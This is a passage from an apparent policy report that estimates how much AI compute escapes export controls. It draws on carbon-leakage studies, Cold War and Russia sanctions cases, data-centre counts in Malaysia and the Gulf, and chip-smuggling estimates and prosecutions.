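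A newer review, *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), gives higher figures. It covers only carbon markets, in which firms trade a limited number of emission permits. The modelled leakage rates ranged from −8 to 90 percent, with a mean of 27 percent. Models of the whole economy gave rates about 17 percentage points lower than models of a single sector or fuel. The rate also fell by nearly 5 percentage points for each additional 10 percent of world emissions the policy covered.

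Chen and colleagues also reviewed evidence from working carbon markets. For trade in goods, they combined 13 estimates from three studies and found no statistically significant effect. Most of this evidence comes from the early phases of the European Union's market, when governments gave vulnerable industries many of their permits free. Those firms had little reason to leave, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a rule that seriously burdens firms.

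Across 25 estimates from four studies, firms under a carbon market put significantly more new investment into places outside it. The effect was stronger in industries that trade heavily and need less capital. It appeared even in China's pilot markets, where permits averaged only about $5 per tonne of carbon dioxide and the studies covered four years. Some Chinese firms also shifted emissions to sister companies outside the pilots, but a study of multinationals in the European carbon market found no significant shift of this kind.

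Investment is the more useful comparison for AI. A steelworks may run for decades, so a carbon price may affect where a company builds its next plant long before an old one closes. The world's stock of AI chips has grown so fast that most of it is only a few years old, and companies are constantly choosing sites for new chips. A rule that affects only new investment can therefore change where computing power is located within a few years.

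Electricity is the closest physical parallel to rented compute, because a buyer can switch to a supplier elsewhere through an existing cable. Studies in the review found that members of the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon market for power plants in the north-eastern United States, imported more electricity from neighbouring states, mainly from gas-fired plants. The pooled increase in coal generation outside the market was small but significant, and the estimate for other fuels was larger but much less certain. For California's carbon market, one modelling study estimated leakage at 45 percent, well above the usual figure for goods.

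When imported gas power replaced local coal power, more generation leaked than emissions did, because gas emits much less carbon than coal per unit of electricity. Counting relocated chips could similarly give a wrong picture of how much risk has moved.

### Why some industries move and others stay

For years economists expected strict environmental rules to drive factories abroad but found little evidence that they did. Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005), in *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, suspected that averages were hiding the effect. They examined 382 American manufacturing industries between 1978 and 1992 to see whether net imports rose when an industry's pollution-control costs rose. On average, a 20 percent increase in those costs went with an increase of less than 1 percent in net imports, relative to the industry's sales.

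They then separated the industries by how hard they were to move, using the cost of transporting the product, the cost of the plant, and how tightly firms cluster together. Imports responded eight times as strongly to environmental costs in the more mobile industries as in the less mobile ones. Plant costs explained most of the difference. Trade with developing countries, where rules were generally looser, also responded about five times as strongly as trade overall.

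The heaviest polluters were among the least mobile industries. Cement is costly to ship and its plants are expensive, so cement makers mostly stayed where they were and paid the costs of regulation. Earlier researchers had therefore looked for relocation in the industries where it was least likely.

By these measures, a developer that rents compute is highly mobile. Sending data abroad costs little compared with a training run, and the developer hasn't had to pay for a building. A company that owns its data centre is less mobile, more like a cement maker, at least until it plans its next one. Researchers cluster in a few cities, but they can use machines on another continent without moving. The AI activity that a regulator most wants to watch may therefore be among the easiest to move, the reverse of the pattern in polluting industry.

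The incentive to move also differs. Pollution control cost the average industry about 1 percent of what it spent on materials, and wages or infrastructure could easily outweigh that. An export control can deny a developer the best chips. A reporting duty for cloud customers would be closer to the environmental case, since it adds a modest cost and leaves the activity legal. The weak average effect in manufacturing is therefore some evidence that moderate duties would not push much activity elsewhere, though customers who value secrecy may still move. It is of little use for predicting the effect of outright denial.

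### Cold War export controls

From 1949 the United States and its allies limited sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. The Heritage Foundation listed CoCom's members as Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. Some nonmember countries cooperated informally, but *Technology and East-West Trade*, a study of the system, called their help somewhat unpredictable.

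Nobody has produced a credible leakage rate for CoCom. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reported that even basic figures were lacking, such as the share of American exports that the controls affected. Without that figure, there is no estimate of how much the controls blocked. A National Academies panel also noted that diversion can happen at many stages of a sale and is often hard to detect, so the amount that got through is equally unclear.

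Case records show some of the routes that diverted goods took. An American official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Moscow’s Technology Parasites* thought that most diversions went through Western Europe, and so largely through American allies. In the best-known breach, also from inside the alliance, a Japanese subsidiary of Toshiba and the Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg supplied machine tools and controllers that could make quieter submarine propellers. Wrubel's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* uses the case to examine CoCom's shortcomings. These cases are a reason not to assume that controlled chips are safe from diversion once they reach a top-tier country.

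The panel also concluded that many of the most serious losses, including a radar that lets fighter aircraft find targets flying below them, came through espionage, which export controls do little to prevent. One stolen design could serve a whole Soviet weapons programme. Espionage is a smaller threat to controls on compute, because a spy who steals a chip design still doesn't have 50,000 chips. The Soviet thefts are much closer to the theft of model weights, since a single copy of the weights is enough to use them.

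### Controlled goods reaching Russia since 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and others restricted 50 types of goods that Russian arms makers need, including integrated circuits and computer-controlled machine tools. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures, so researchers often add up what other countries report selling to it. Korhonen and Simola (2024) call these figures mirror statistics in *High-priority battlefield items and television sets*.

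*Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) found that Russia's imports of the restricted goods fell by more than half in value and stayed down for a long time, although the war had increased its need for them. Direct sales from the sanctioning countries almost stopped. China's share rose from 25–30 percent before the war to 75–85 percent.

An earlier study found far less encouraging results. The KSE Institute (2024), a research body at the Kyiv School of Economics, put Russia's imports of priority battlefield goods at $8.77 billion in the first ten months of 2023, only 10 percent below the level before sanctions. According to a summary by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the study used records of individual transactions and found that imports of other military components were down by about 29 percent.

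The size of the fall in Russia's total imports changes the conclusion about leakage. Suppose the sanctioning countries supplied $60 of every $100 of these goods before the war, which fits Risinger and Hilgenstock's finding that they supplied more than half. Suppose also that their direct sales fell to zero and that other countries would otherwise have kept selling the remaining $40. If total imports fell to $50, Russia replaced $10 of the $60 it lost, a leakage rate of about 17 percent. If they fell only to $90, it replaced $50 of the $60, or about 83 percent.

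Both figures are uncertain. The lower rate could be too low because mirror statistics omit the United Arab Emirates, include only partial data for Hong Kong, and depend on reports from sellers who may fear sanctions. The higher rate is based on dollar values, so it overstates the quantity Russia regained where Russia paid more for each item. Both calculations also ignore the extra goods Russia would have bought for the war if it could, which inflates both rates.

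Differences between products may be more informative than the total. China makes its own power converters, and by 2023 it had replaced nearly all of the sanctioning countries' sales of them to Russia. It could not do the same for processors and some other integrated circuits, and Hong Kong took over that trade. Risinger and Hilgenstock think this could mean that most of these chips still come from the sanctioning countries and pass through Hong Kong. Russia changed supplier when a good substitute existed, but otherwise it seems to have kept buying the original product through a longer route. The best AI chips, like the processors, have no good substitute.

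Russia also paid more. In 2025 China charged it about four times what other customers paid, though part of this gap existed before the war and the figure depends on the method used. Across all suppliers, Russia's premium over world prices was below 50 percent for most of the war. Even a fourfold price did not stop the trade, because a government at war will pay it. A well-funded AI laboratory might also pay a high premium, but it needs so many chips that the total bill would matter more.

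Scale also affects how a buyer can evade controls. The KSE Institute (2026) argues that spies and tricks aren't enough to buy on the scale of Russia's war effort, which requires a network of distributors and, above all, jurisdictions that don't observe the controls. Someone building a frontier training cluster needs similar help. But an AI server is large, expensive and has a serial number, whereas the components in a missile may be cheap parts that distributors sell by the thousand. Officials therefore have a better chance of following AI chips abroad than missile components, provided they have the staff and legal powers to track them.

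### The range, and how far it carries over

| Case | Leakage rate | Closest counterpart in AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| British bank capital rules | About 33%, probably a lower bound | Renting from existing foreign data centres |
| Carbon policy, models | Usually 5–25% | Gradual relocation across a whole industry |
| California electricity, model | 45% | Renting over a network |
| Carbon markets, observed trade in goods | No significant effect | Mild duties with generous exemptions |
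| Russian battlefield goods | Roughly 17–83%, depending on the data | Reshipped chips and domestic substitutes |
| CoCom | Unknown | Covert diversion and theft of designs |

Leakage rates ranged from about zero to more than 80 percent, but they measure different things, so averaging them would make no sense. Leakage was high where buyers could get a similar product from a supplier already outside the rule, and low where companies would have had to rebuild a factory to escape a small cost. If that pattern holds, rented compute should leak more than manufacturing did. While buyers could legally rent from foreign data centres with spare capacity, recovering a third or more of the denied compute would have been in line with the banking and electricity cases.

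Compute may still move less than loans or electricity did, because the United States and its partners control the supply of the best chips and US rules apply to those chips abroad. Since November 2026, US rules have also covered large compute rentals to Chinese companies, which makes the banking figure less useful for predicting what happens next. The Russian case is a reason not to rely too much on legal reach, because those controls also applied to resale through third countries, yet Western components still turn up in Russian weapons.

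None of the observed cases gives good evidence of 100 percent leakage, the point at which a rule aimed at weakly monitored developers would stop reducing their compute. In the carbon studies, investment moved even though trade in goods showed no clear change, which suggests looking at where firms decide to build next when studying those that leave strong oversight.

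## Counts of chips and data centres by country

No public register lists the world's AI chips, so researchers infer where compute has gone from satellite images of data centres, building permits, company announcements, customs records and cloud providers' catalogues. Such counts can show that a country has gained a great deal of hardware, but rarely who uses it or whether its owner would have built elsewhere under different rules.

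### How researchers count compute

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, keeps a public list of large AI data centres, and its *Methodology* explains how staff compile the list. They learn of a site from the news, a company statement or another database, then look for it in satellite images. They can tell an AI data centre from a warehouse by its rows of cooling units, backup generators and electrical substation. Permits and grid operators' announcements of new customers add detail. In the United States, for example, a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application can show how many there are and how much power they supply.

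Cooling equipment is a useful clue because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the building has to remove. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit. From the cooling capacity, Epoch works out the IT power, meaning the electricity available to the computing equipment alone. It then estimates the number of chips:

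*chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the server and network)*

Epoch usually infers the type of chip from what the owner was buying at the time. It then expresses the site's computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match the site's speed on 8-bit numbers. Epoch estimates that its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. The chip count is less certain because it also depends on the guess about chip type.

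On 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that its list covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Sites below 100 megawatts often go unnoticed, and some large ones are hard to assess from above. A standard Amazon data centre has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Data on China are especially incomplete. When the list had 86 sites, only three were Chinese. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualisation of Epoch's data, attributes this to the limits of open sources. A Federal Reserve (2026) note that uses Epoch's data on computing clusters treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds and leaves China out of its chart of planned expansion.

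Customs and sales records include small shipments that satellites would miss, but the address on an invoice may not be where the chips end up. Sales billed to Singapore have made up about 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue, but more than 99 percent of the equipment sold went elsewhere, according to *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

Researchers can also check where the big cloud companies offer AI chips for rent. Vili Lehdonvirta and colleagues at Oxford mapped public cloud chips by country in 2024. *Global Data Center Distribution by Region and Operator*, a secondary overview, cites studies that found specialised AI data centres in only 32 countries and estimated that the United States and China operate more than 90 percent of them. Cloud catalogues are good for identifying countries with no AI chips for rent, but they are a poor guide to each country's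 share because they omit the number of chips at each location and the clusters that companies keep for themselves.

### Who hosts the chips and who controls them

The newest country shares come from an Epoch tool that combines customs records with data on domestic production. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which summarises the October 2026 results, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries.

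*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025), an earlier count that used a different method, produced similar figures from data on about 500 large AI systems. In March 2025 the United States hosted around 75 percent of their combined performance and China around 15 percent. China's share had been about 40 percent at the start of 2022, nine months before the first chip controls.

The fall in China's share from 40 to 15 percent is weak evidence that the controls had an effect. Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether China's earlier rise was real or came from limited data. American companies also built very quickly after 2022, so China's share could have fallen even while its stock of chips grew.

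Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Some of these companies' chips are outside the United States, so ownership figures do not show how much compute is in each country.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examines who runs data centres abroad. The researchers searched 193 countries with an AI tool, checked the sources by hand, and found 775 projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but these made up 48 percent of the total value. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of value was 56 percent. Projects operated by Chinese companies made up 5 percent of the total value, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate.

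The researchers could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the value. American companies ran three quarters of the rest. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before most of the recent growth in Southeast Asia, and include planned projects that may never open. The study also uses investment as a proxy for compute, although a dollar buys more construction in some countries than in others.

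Richardson and colleagues suggest that data centre operators could keep records and enforce rules for their home governments. If training moves from Virginia to an American-run site in Brazil, US law can still apply to the operator.

Counts by location can also understate how much computing power a country's developers can use. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, cites an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented capacity abroad makes up 23 percent of China's computing power in 2026. If China hosts 10 percent of the world's computing power, and that supplies the other 77 percent of what its companies use, they have access to about 13 percent of the world's total. This figure is rough because the two estimates cover different periods.

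These counts include chips used to answer chatbot queries, rank videos or serve ordinary businesses, so they do not measure the share of frontier training that is well monitored, even if one regards American oversight as strong. In 2026 Epoch AI concluded that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers.

### Johor and its neighbours

Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, has grown faster than almost any other data centre market. It had no data centres in 2020, according to Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom*. Its contracted capacity, meaning the capacity customers have signed up for, rose from under 400 megawatts at the end of 2023 to above 2.3 gigawatts by August 2026, according to Structure Research figures reported by 华尔街见闻. Some of that capacity is in unfinished buildings, and not all of it is for AI.

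One campus gives a better idea of how many AI chips have arrived. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* tracks a site in Johor that belongs to the data centre company DayOne. The site had about 34,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, 282,000 in January 2026 and 584,000 in October 2026, a seventeenfold increase in under two years. For a time it ranked fifth by power among the AI data centres Epoch knew of. Epoch does not know who owns the chips.

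The Nusajaya campus alone now has nearly twelve times the compute that the AI Diffusion Framework's country cap of about 50,000 chips would have allowed Malaysia. The cap would have been a serious obstacle to the campus, at least without validated end user status. The November 2026 rule requires a licence when a data centre provides a set amount of compute to Chinese companies, and the campus has about 770 times that amount.

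American and Chinese companies have both put billions of dollars into Malaysian data centres, according to *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA*, the Portuguese version of a New York Times article (Satariano and Wu, 2026). Using investment filings, trade records and industry data, the Times later found that companies with partial Chinese ownership or Chinese customers built at least 29 of 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, as summarised in *US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026). These companies' customers include Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

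That is 34 percent of the sites. Garcia Herrero estimated that 32 percent of working capacity in the same four countries is linked to China through known owners or tenants. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the figure would be 63 percent. In Malaysia and Thailand, it is above 45 percent on known links alone. A link to China may mean only that a Chinese investor owns part of the building, so these percentages don't directly measure how much compute Chinese developers use.

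Tenants can also easily leave most of the region's data centres. Garcia Herrero finds that 84 percent are colocation sites, where a landlord provides the building and power and customers rent space. Companies built the other 16 percent for their own use.

### The Gulf campuses

Data-centre plans in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates depend on US licences for advanced chips. In May 2025 the Emirati company G42 announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi with American partners. One gigawatt is for Stargate UAE, a project with OpenAI, which scheduled the first 200 megawatts for 2026. In November 2025 Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced plans for a 500-megawatt data centre with Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceXAI.

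That month the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Even if one GB300 counts as five H100s, each company's allowance is 175,000 H100-equivalents, less than a third of what the Nusajaya campus now holds. The announced campuses would hold far more chips than those first approvals allow. At full size, the one in Abu Dhabi would draw about a quarter as much power as all 99 data centres on Epoch's list in late November 2026 combined.

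War has made the schedules doubtful. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. In July, 华尔街见闻 reported in a headline that an attack had again hit Amazon's data centre in Bahrain.

Chips in the Gulf also differ from Chinese rentals in Malaysia. The US government approved the Gulf sales, and American developers are among the intended users of both projects, so compute there is not leakage as long as the buyers keep to their licences. The projects may still lower the well-monitored share of compute if frontier training moves there from a place with stronger oversight.

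### Chip rules and the other reasons for choosing a site

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. In the United States, such a site would be worth about $10 billion over its life. The paper then changes one condition at a time to estimate how much of that value the owner would lose.

| Change to a US data centre | Value lost |
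|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Doubling of electricity prices | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| Loss of typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

Delay is expensive because a site of this size can initially earn nearly $200 million a month. Land and labour costs matter much less because most of the money goes on equipment that costs about the same everywhere. The UAE ranked first among the ten countries and the United States second, largely because they build fastest. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that, before allowing for the war, it takes about 22 months to get from project approval to running chips in the UAE and 24 in the United States. Germany, the slowest, came last.

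The listed costs don't include chip licences, but the figures for delay give an idea of how much a licence might matter. Chips usually arrive at the end of construction, so a company that applies early may lose nothing by waiting six months for a licence. If the wait holds up a finished building for a year, the company loses more than it would from a doubling of electricity prices. If officials are going to refuse the licence, cheap power doesn't help. On this reasoning, chip rules should have a modest effect on where most companies build and a very large effect on where Chinese companies build.

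The model is a limited test of this because it omits Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and China, describes a site too small for frontier training, and relies on public data, although companies keep most of the relevant figures private.

The distribution of compute among US allies also indicates that good access to chips is not enough to bring data centres to a country. Australia, Italy and South Korea were all in the Framework's top tier, yet Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major publicly known AI cluster operating in any of them. The whole European Union has less than 5 percent of the world's high-performance AI compute. Malaysia and the UAE, which were in a lower tier, have attracted far more investment than many top-tier countries.

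Johor had several advantages unrelated to chip rules. Singapore imports its power and water, and its data centres were using 7 percent of its electricity when it stopped approving new ones in 2019, three years before the first US chip controls. Developers went next door to Malaysia, which had cheap land, plentiful energy and a government eager for the investment (Fortune, 2025). The region also has fast-growing digital markets, which Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, lists with land and electricity as attractions for both American and Chinese companies. The American companies could have bought the same chips at home, so export controls can hardly be why they came.

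Cheap land and power explain why a developer would choose Johor over Singapore, but not why a Chinese developer would train outside China. Chinese data centres had spare space, with only 71.4 percent of their racks filled on average by the end of June 2026, according to official figures reported by 华尔街见闻. But they lacked high-end chips for training very large models. People in the industry said Chinese companies commonly compromise by training models abroad and running the finished models at home.

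That division of labour is strong evidence that the controls affected where computing is done. A company usually wants to run its finished models near its users, but training can happen anywhere with enough land, water and power, as Fortune noted in another 2025 article. Without the controls, a Chinese company could have trained its models in one of the half-empty buildings at home. Some of the Chinese capacity would probably be in Southeast Asia anyway, because companies such as ByteDance have many users there.

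The counts don't allow a precise estimate of the controls' effect. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks after the first controls, so the worldwide AI boom and the restrictions began almost together. Structure Research's figures for Johor start at the end of 2023, so there is no earlier trend to compare them with. Caixin's *AI Computing Boom Drives Data Center Expansion Across Asia-Pacific* (2026) attributes the regional boom to both AI demand and the rivalry between the United States and China, but doesn't estimate how much each contributed.

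If about a third of the region's capacity is linked to China, the controls can explain at most roughly that third, and the rest came for other reasons. This limit would be nearly twice as high if most of the unknown tenants turned out to be Chinese.

### Where US developers train

In late November 2026, the five largest data centres on Epoch AI's list were all in the United States. The table compares them with the Nusajaya campus.

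| Site | Developer or owner | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI, Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic, Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |
| Nusajaya, Malaysia | DayOne; chip owner unknown | 473 | 584,000 |

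Google also has a site with more than 600,000 H100-equivalents in Pryor, Oklahoma. All five of the developers that Epoch AI considers the leaders in compute at the end of 2025 (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI) therefore have a very large site in the United States or rent one from a partner. They may train their best models elsewhere, since companies also use these sites to serve customers and often keep the details of their rental agreements secret. But a company planning a very large training run has good reason to use its biggest cluster, and the biggest known clusters are in the United States.

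Nothing in these inventories suggests that a US developer has moved frontier training abroad because of chip rules. A developer would have had little reason to, since the rules let American companies use advanced chips at home without a licence, and building abroad can only add restrictions. OpenAI's Abu Dhabi project adds to its capacity in Texas rather than replacing it.

Slow permits, crowded power grids and local opposition are more likely to push American developers abroad. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a one-year delay to American projects drops the United States from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Three of those four would be familiar to American companies, and the fourth already has an OpenAI project.

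The tiers may help to keep American developers at home, but the counts are little evidence of this because the United States led before the tiers existed. In Pilz and colleagues' data, it already had about 70 percent of AI supercomputer performance at the start of 2019, more than three years before the first chip controls.

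## Estimates and legal records of chip smuggling

Counts of data centres by country miss chips that buyers declared for one country but sent to another. Researchers estimate this trade from court papers, customs figures, advertisements and interviews with dealers. This evidence leaves little doubt that restricted Nvidia chips have reached China in large numbers since late 2023, but the quantity is much less certain. Central estimates range from about 100,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 alone to well over a million by late 2026.

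### Estimates built from scattered signs

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated chip smuggling to China in 2024. They began with reports from six news outlets that had independently found evidence of large-scale smuggling, including one order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million. They then searched three Chinese online platforms and found 57 advertisements for restricted servers and 75 for single chips. Among sellers who stated their stock, those selling servers had about 1,200 chips on average and those selling single chips had about 400. At those averages, the advertisements would represent roughly 100,000 H100s on offer in December 2024. Some of the advertisements were probably fake, and the biggest deals would probably never appear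 online.

To estimate a total from these signs, Grunewald and Fist mainly multiplied the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year. They knew neither number, so they gave each a range and had a computer try many combinations. A later study that reused their ranges gives them as 38 to 150 vendors and 204 to 12,000 chips per vendor. Multiplying the low ends gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million. Most of this uncertainty comes from the much wider range for sales per vendor. Grunewald and Fist's final range was 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. On those figures, smuggling supplied between 1 and 40 percent of the training compute that China acquired in 2024.

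In October 2023, the same two researchers estimated a 50% chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024 if smugglers made a concerted effort. Their later median estimate is eleven times as high. They raised it after journalists found dealers selling hundreds or thousands of chips at a time, so models of this kind depend heavily on what reporters happen to uncover.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the size of the trade from both the diversion side and the resale side. The diversion estimate starts with public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduces this for allegations that may be false and shipments that may never have arrived, then scales it up for undetected smuggling. Its best guess is that investigators and reporters have found a quarter of the trade, with a plausible range of 10 to 80 percent, based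 partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimate depends heavily on this rate, since every 100,000 known chips would imply a total of 125,000 at 80 percent detection and a million at 10 percent.

Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3 percent of the world's. The figure combines an estimate based on diversion, which has a median of 530,000, with one based on resale, which adapts the CNAS vendor model and comes to about 700,000.

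The interval is probably too narrow, because averaging the two estimates shrinks the range even though they share several cases and so aren't fully independent. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, make up 89 percent of the list of allegations. If Megaspeed's missing chips turned out to be in its warehouses, the list's total would fall from 282,000 to about 171,000. Epoch's model allows for that possibility.

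### The 1.5-gigawatt figure

The highest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that sells a model of where each AI chip is made and where it goes. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips are in China. The figure excludes the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

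*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) then published supporting public trade data. The value of servers that China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending to China. Much of the gap has an innocent cause, since Taiwan records the country it ships to and China records the country where the goods were made. A Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia therefore appears in China's figure but not in Taiwan's. The trade category also includes ordinary servers that need no licence.

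Prices are stronger evidence, because servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far more than an ordinary server. Nanos and colleagues value the trade visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026. Some of this could be legal, because the US has allowed licensed H200 sales to China since January. Erich Grunewald, one of the CNAS researchers, estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China that way. At eight chips per server and $400,000 per server, those chips would account for about $2 billion. The trade data are good evidence that AI servers reached China through third countries, but they don't confirm the 1.5-gigawatt estimate, which rests on a model whose details only subscribers can see.

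A standard server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 per chip, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million H100s. Newer chips do more work per watt. At the ratio of the Nusajaya campus in Malaysia, about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt, the same power would support about 1.85 million H100-equivalents. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* gives "up to 1.5 million" chips, which assumes one kilowatt per chip.

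| Model | Period | Central figure (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| SemiAnalysis | To late 2026 | 1.2–1.85 million | None given |

The CNAS figure in the table is lower than its estimate of 140,000 chips because many of those chips were older A100s, each of which counts as less than one H100. The row for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, gives an estimate by its analyst Aqib Zakaria, as Epoch AI reports it.

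Much of the spread between the estimates comes from the dates they cover. SemiAnalysis includes most of 2026, when there were more chips and they were more powerful. The estimates also assume different mixes of chips. Epoch assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each worth more than two H100s, whereas ChinaTalk assumed more H100s. The 2024 chip counts are close, at 169,000 for Epoch and 136,000 for CNAS. But this is weak confirmation, because Epoch borrowed the CNAS method and ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure. SemiAnalysis works from production data and is more independent.

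### From smuggled chips to a leakage rate

Nobody has a good estimate of how many chips China would have bought without the controls, so any leakage rate for smuggling is only illustrative. Epoch estimates that the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. China had about 2 million, of which 1.3 million were legal imports or domestic chips and the rest were smuggled. If China would otherwise have held 20 percent of the world total, or 4.4 million, the controls left a gap of 3.1 million, and smuggling filled about a fifth of it. Across Epoch's interval, that share ranges from a tenth to a half. If China would have held 15 percent instead, the central estimate is a third.

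These rates cover only chips physically in China. In *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) estimates that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely together make up almost half of China's AI compute.

The timing fits the view that the controls caused the smuggling. Allen's 2025 *Written Testimony* to Congress noted no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before the US tightened its rules in October 2023. Industry sources told Allen that large operations were under way by early 2024. Another burst followed when the US stopped sales of the H20, a chip made for China, in April 2025. According to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*, the Financial Times used sales contracts and company documents to trace $1 billion worth of smuggled chips sold in China over the next three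 months.

Smuggling doesn't seem to have been very expensive for buyers. Grunewald and Fist found that smuggled chips in 2024 cost little more than chips sold legally in the United States and were delivered in weeks. But mark-ups vary considerably. In two deals on Epoch's list, brokers sold servers worth $50 million for $103 million and servers worth $180 million for $230 million. A well-funded laboratory could afford either mark-up, so enforcement had probably not yet made chips too expensive for many buyers.

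### What prosecutors have charged and proved

In most known cases, a company in a third country orders chips, declaring that they are for its own use, and intermediaries then send them on to China. The table lists the main US and Singaporean cases.

| Case | Scale | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro staff (US) | $2.5 billion; about 80,000 chips | Charges, March 2026 |
| Hao Global (US) | 1,776 H100s | Plea deal |
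| ALX Solutions (US) | About 1,600 H100s | Arrests, August 2025 |
| Janford Realtor (US) | 400 A100s | Charges, November 2025 |
| Aperia and Li Ming (Singapore) | $390 million; about 15,600 chips | Arrests, early 2025; Aperia's chief executive pleaded not guilty |
| 917 servers (Singapore) | Up to about 7,300 chips | Charge reported November 2026 |

The case against Hao Global, a small Texas company, is the most firmly established of these. Its plea deal treats the 1,776 H100s as having reached China, and the Justice Department valued its completed and attempted exports at $160 million or more. The ALX case, mentioned in GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), involved chips worth tens of millions of dollars. The three smaller US cases together involved about 3,500 H100-equivalents, roughly 0.5% of Epoch's estimate of the whole trade.

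A much larger case involves Super Micro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. A co-founder is among those charged. Prosecutors allege that the defendants steered $2.5 billion worth of servers to a Southeast Asian firm that couldn't have used them, and that brokers sent most of them on to China. The indictment gives specifics for only $510 million worth, which allegedly reached China in April and May 2025. By Epoch's conversion, that is about 29,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 141,000 for the full $2.5 billion.

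Press reports name the buyer as OBON, a firm in Bangkok. Grunewald checks the larger figure against Thailand's data-centre capacity. Servers worth $2.5 billion would need more than 100 megawatts, and the whole country has only a few hundred, so it is hard to see how one little-known company could have installed them there. This check doesn't show where the servers went instead.

The Singaporean cases involve a different legal question, because Singapore is not responsible for enforcing US export rules. In the $390 million case, police acted because they suspected the buyers of misrepresenting where the servers would end up. A court could therefore convict someone without proof that a chip reached China.

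The same caution applies to the 917 servers. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* describes them as smuggled, but the article reports a charge over questionable purchases of servers that "may contain" Nvidia chips. The total of 7,300 chips assumes that every server contains eight chips.

### Megaspeed

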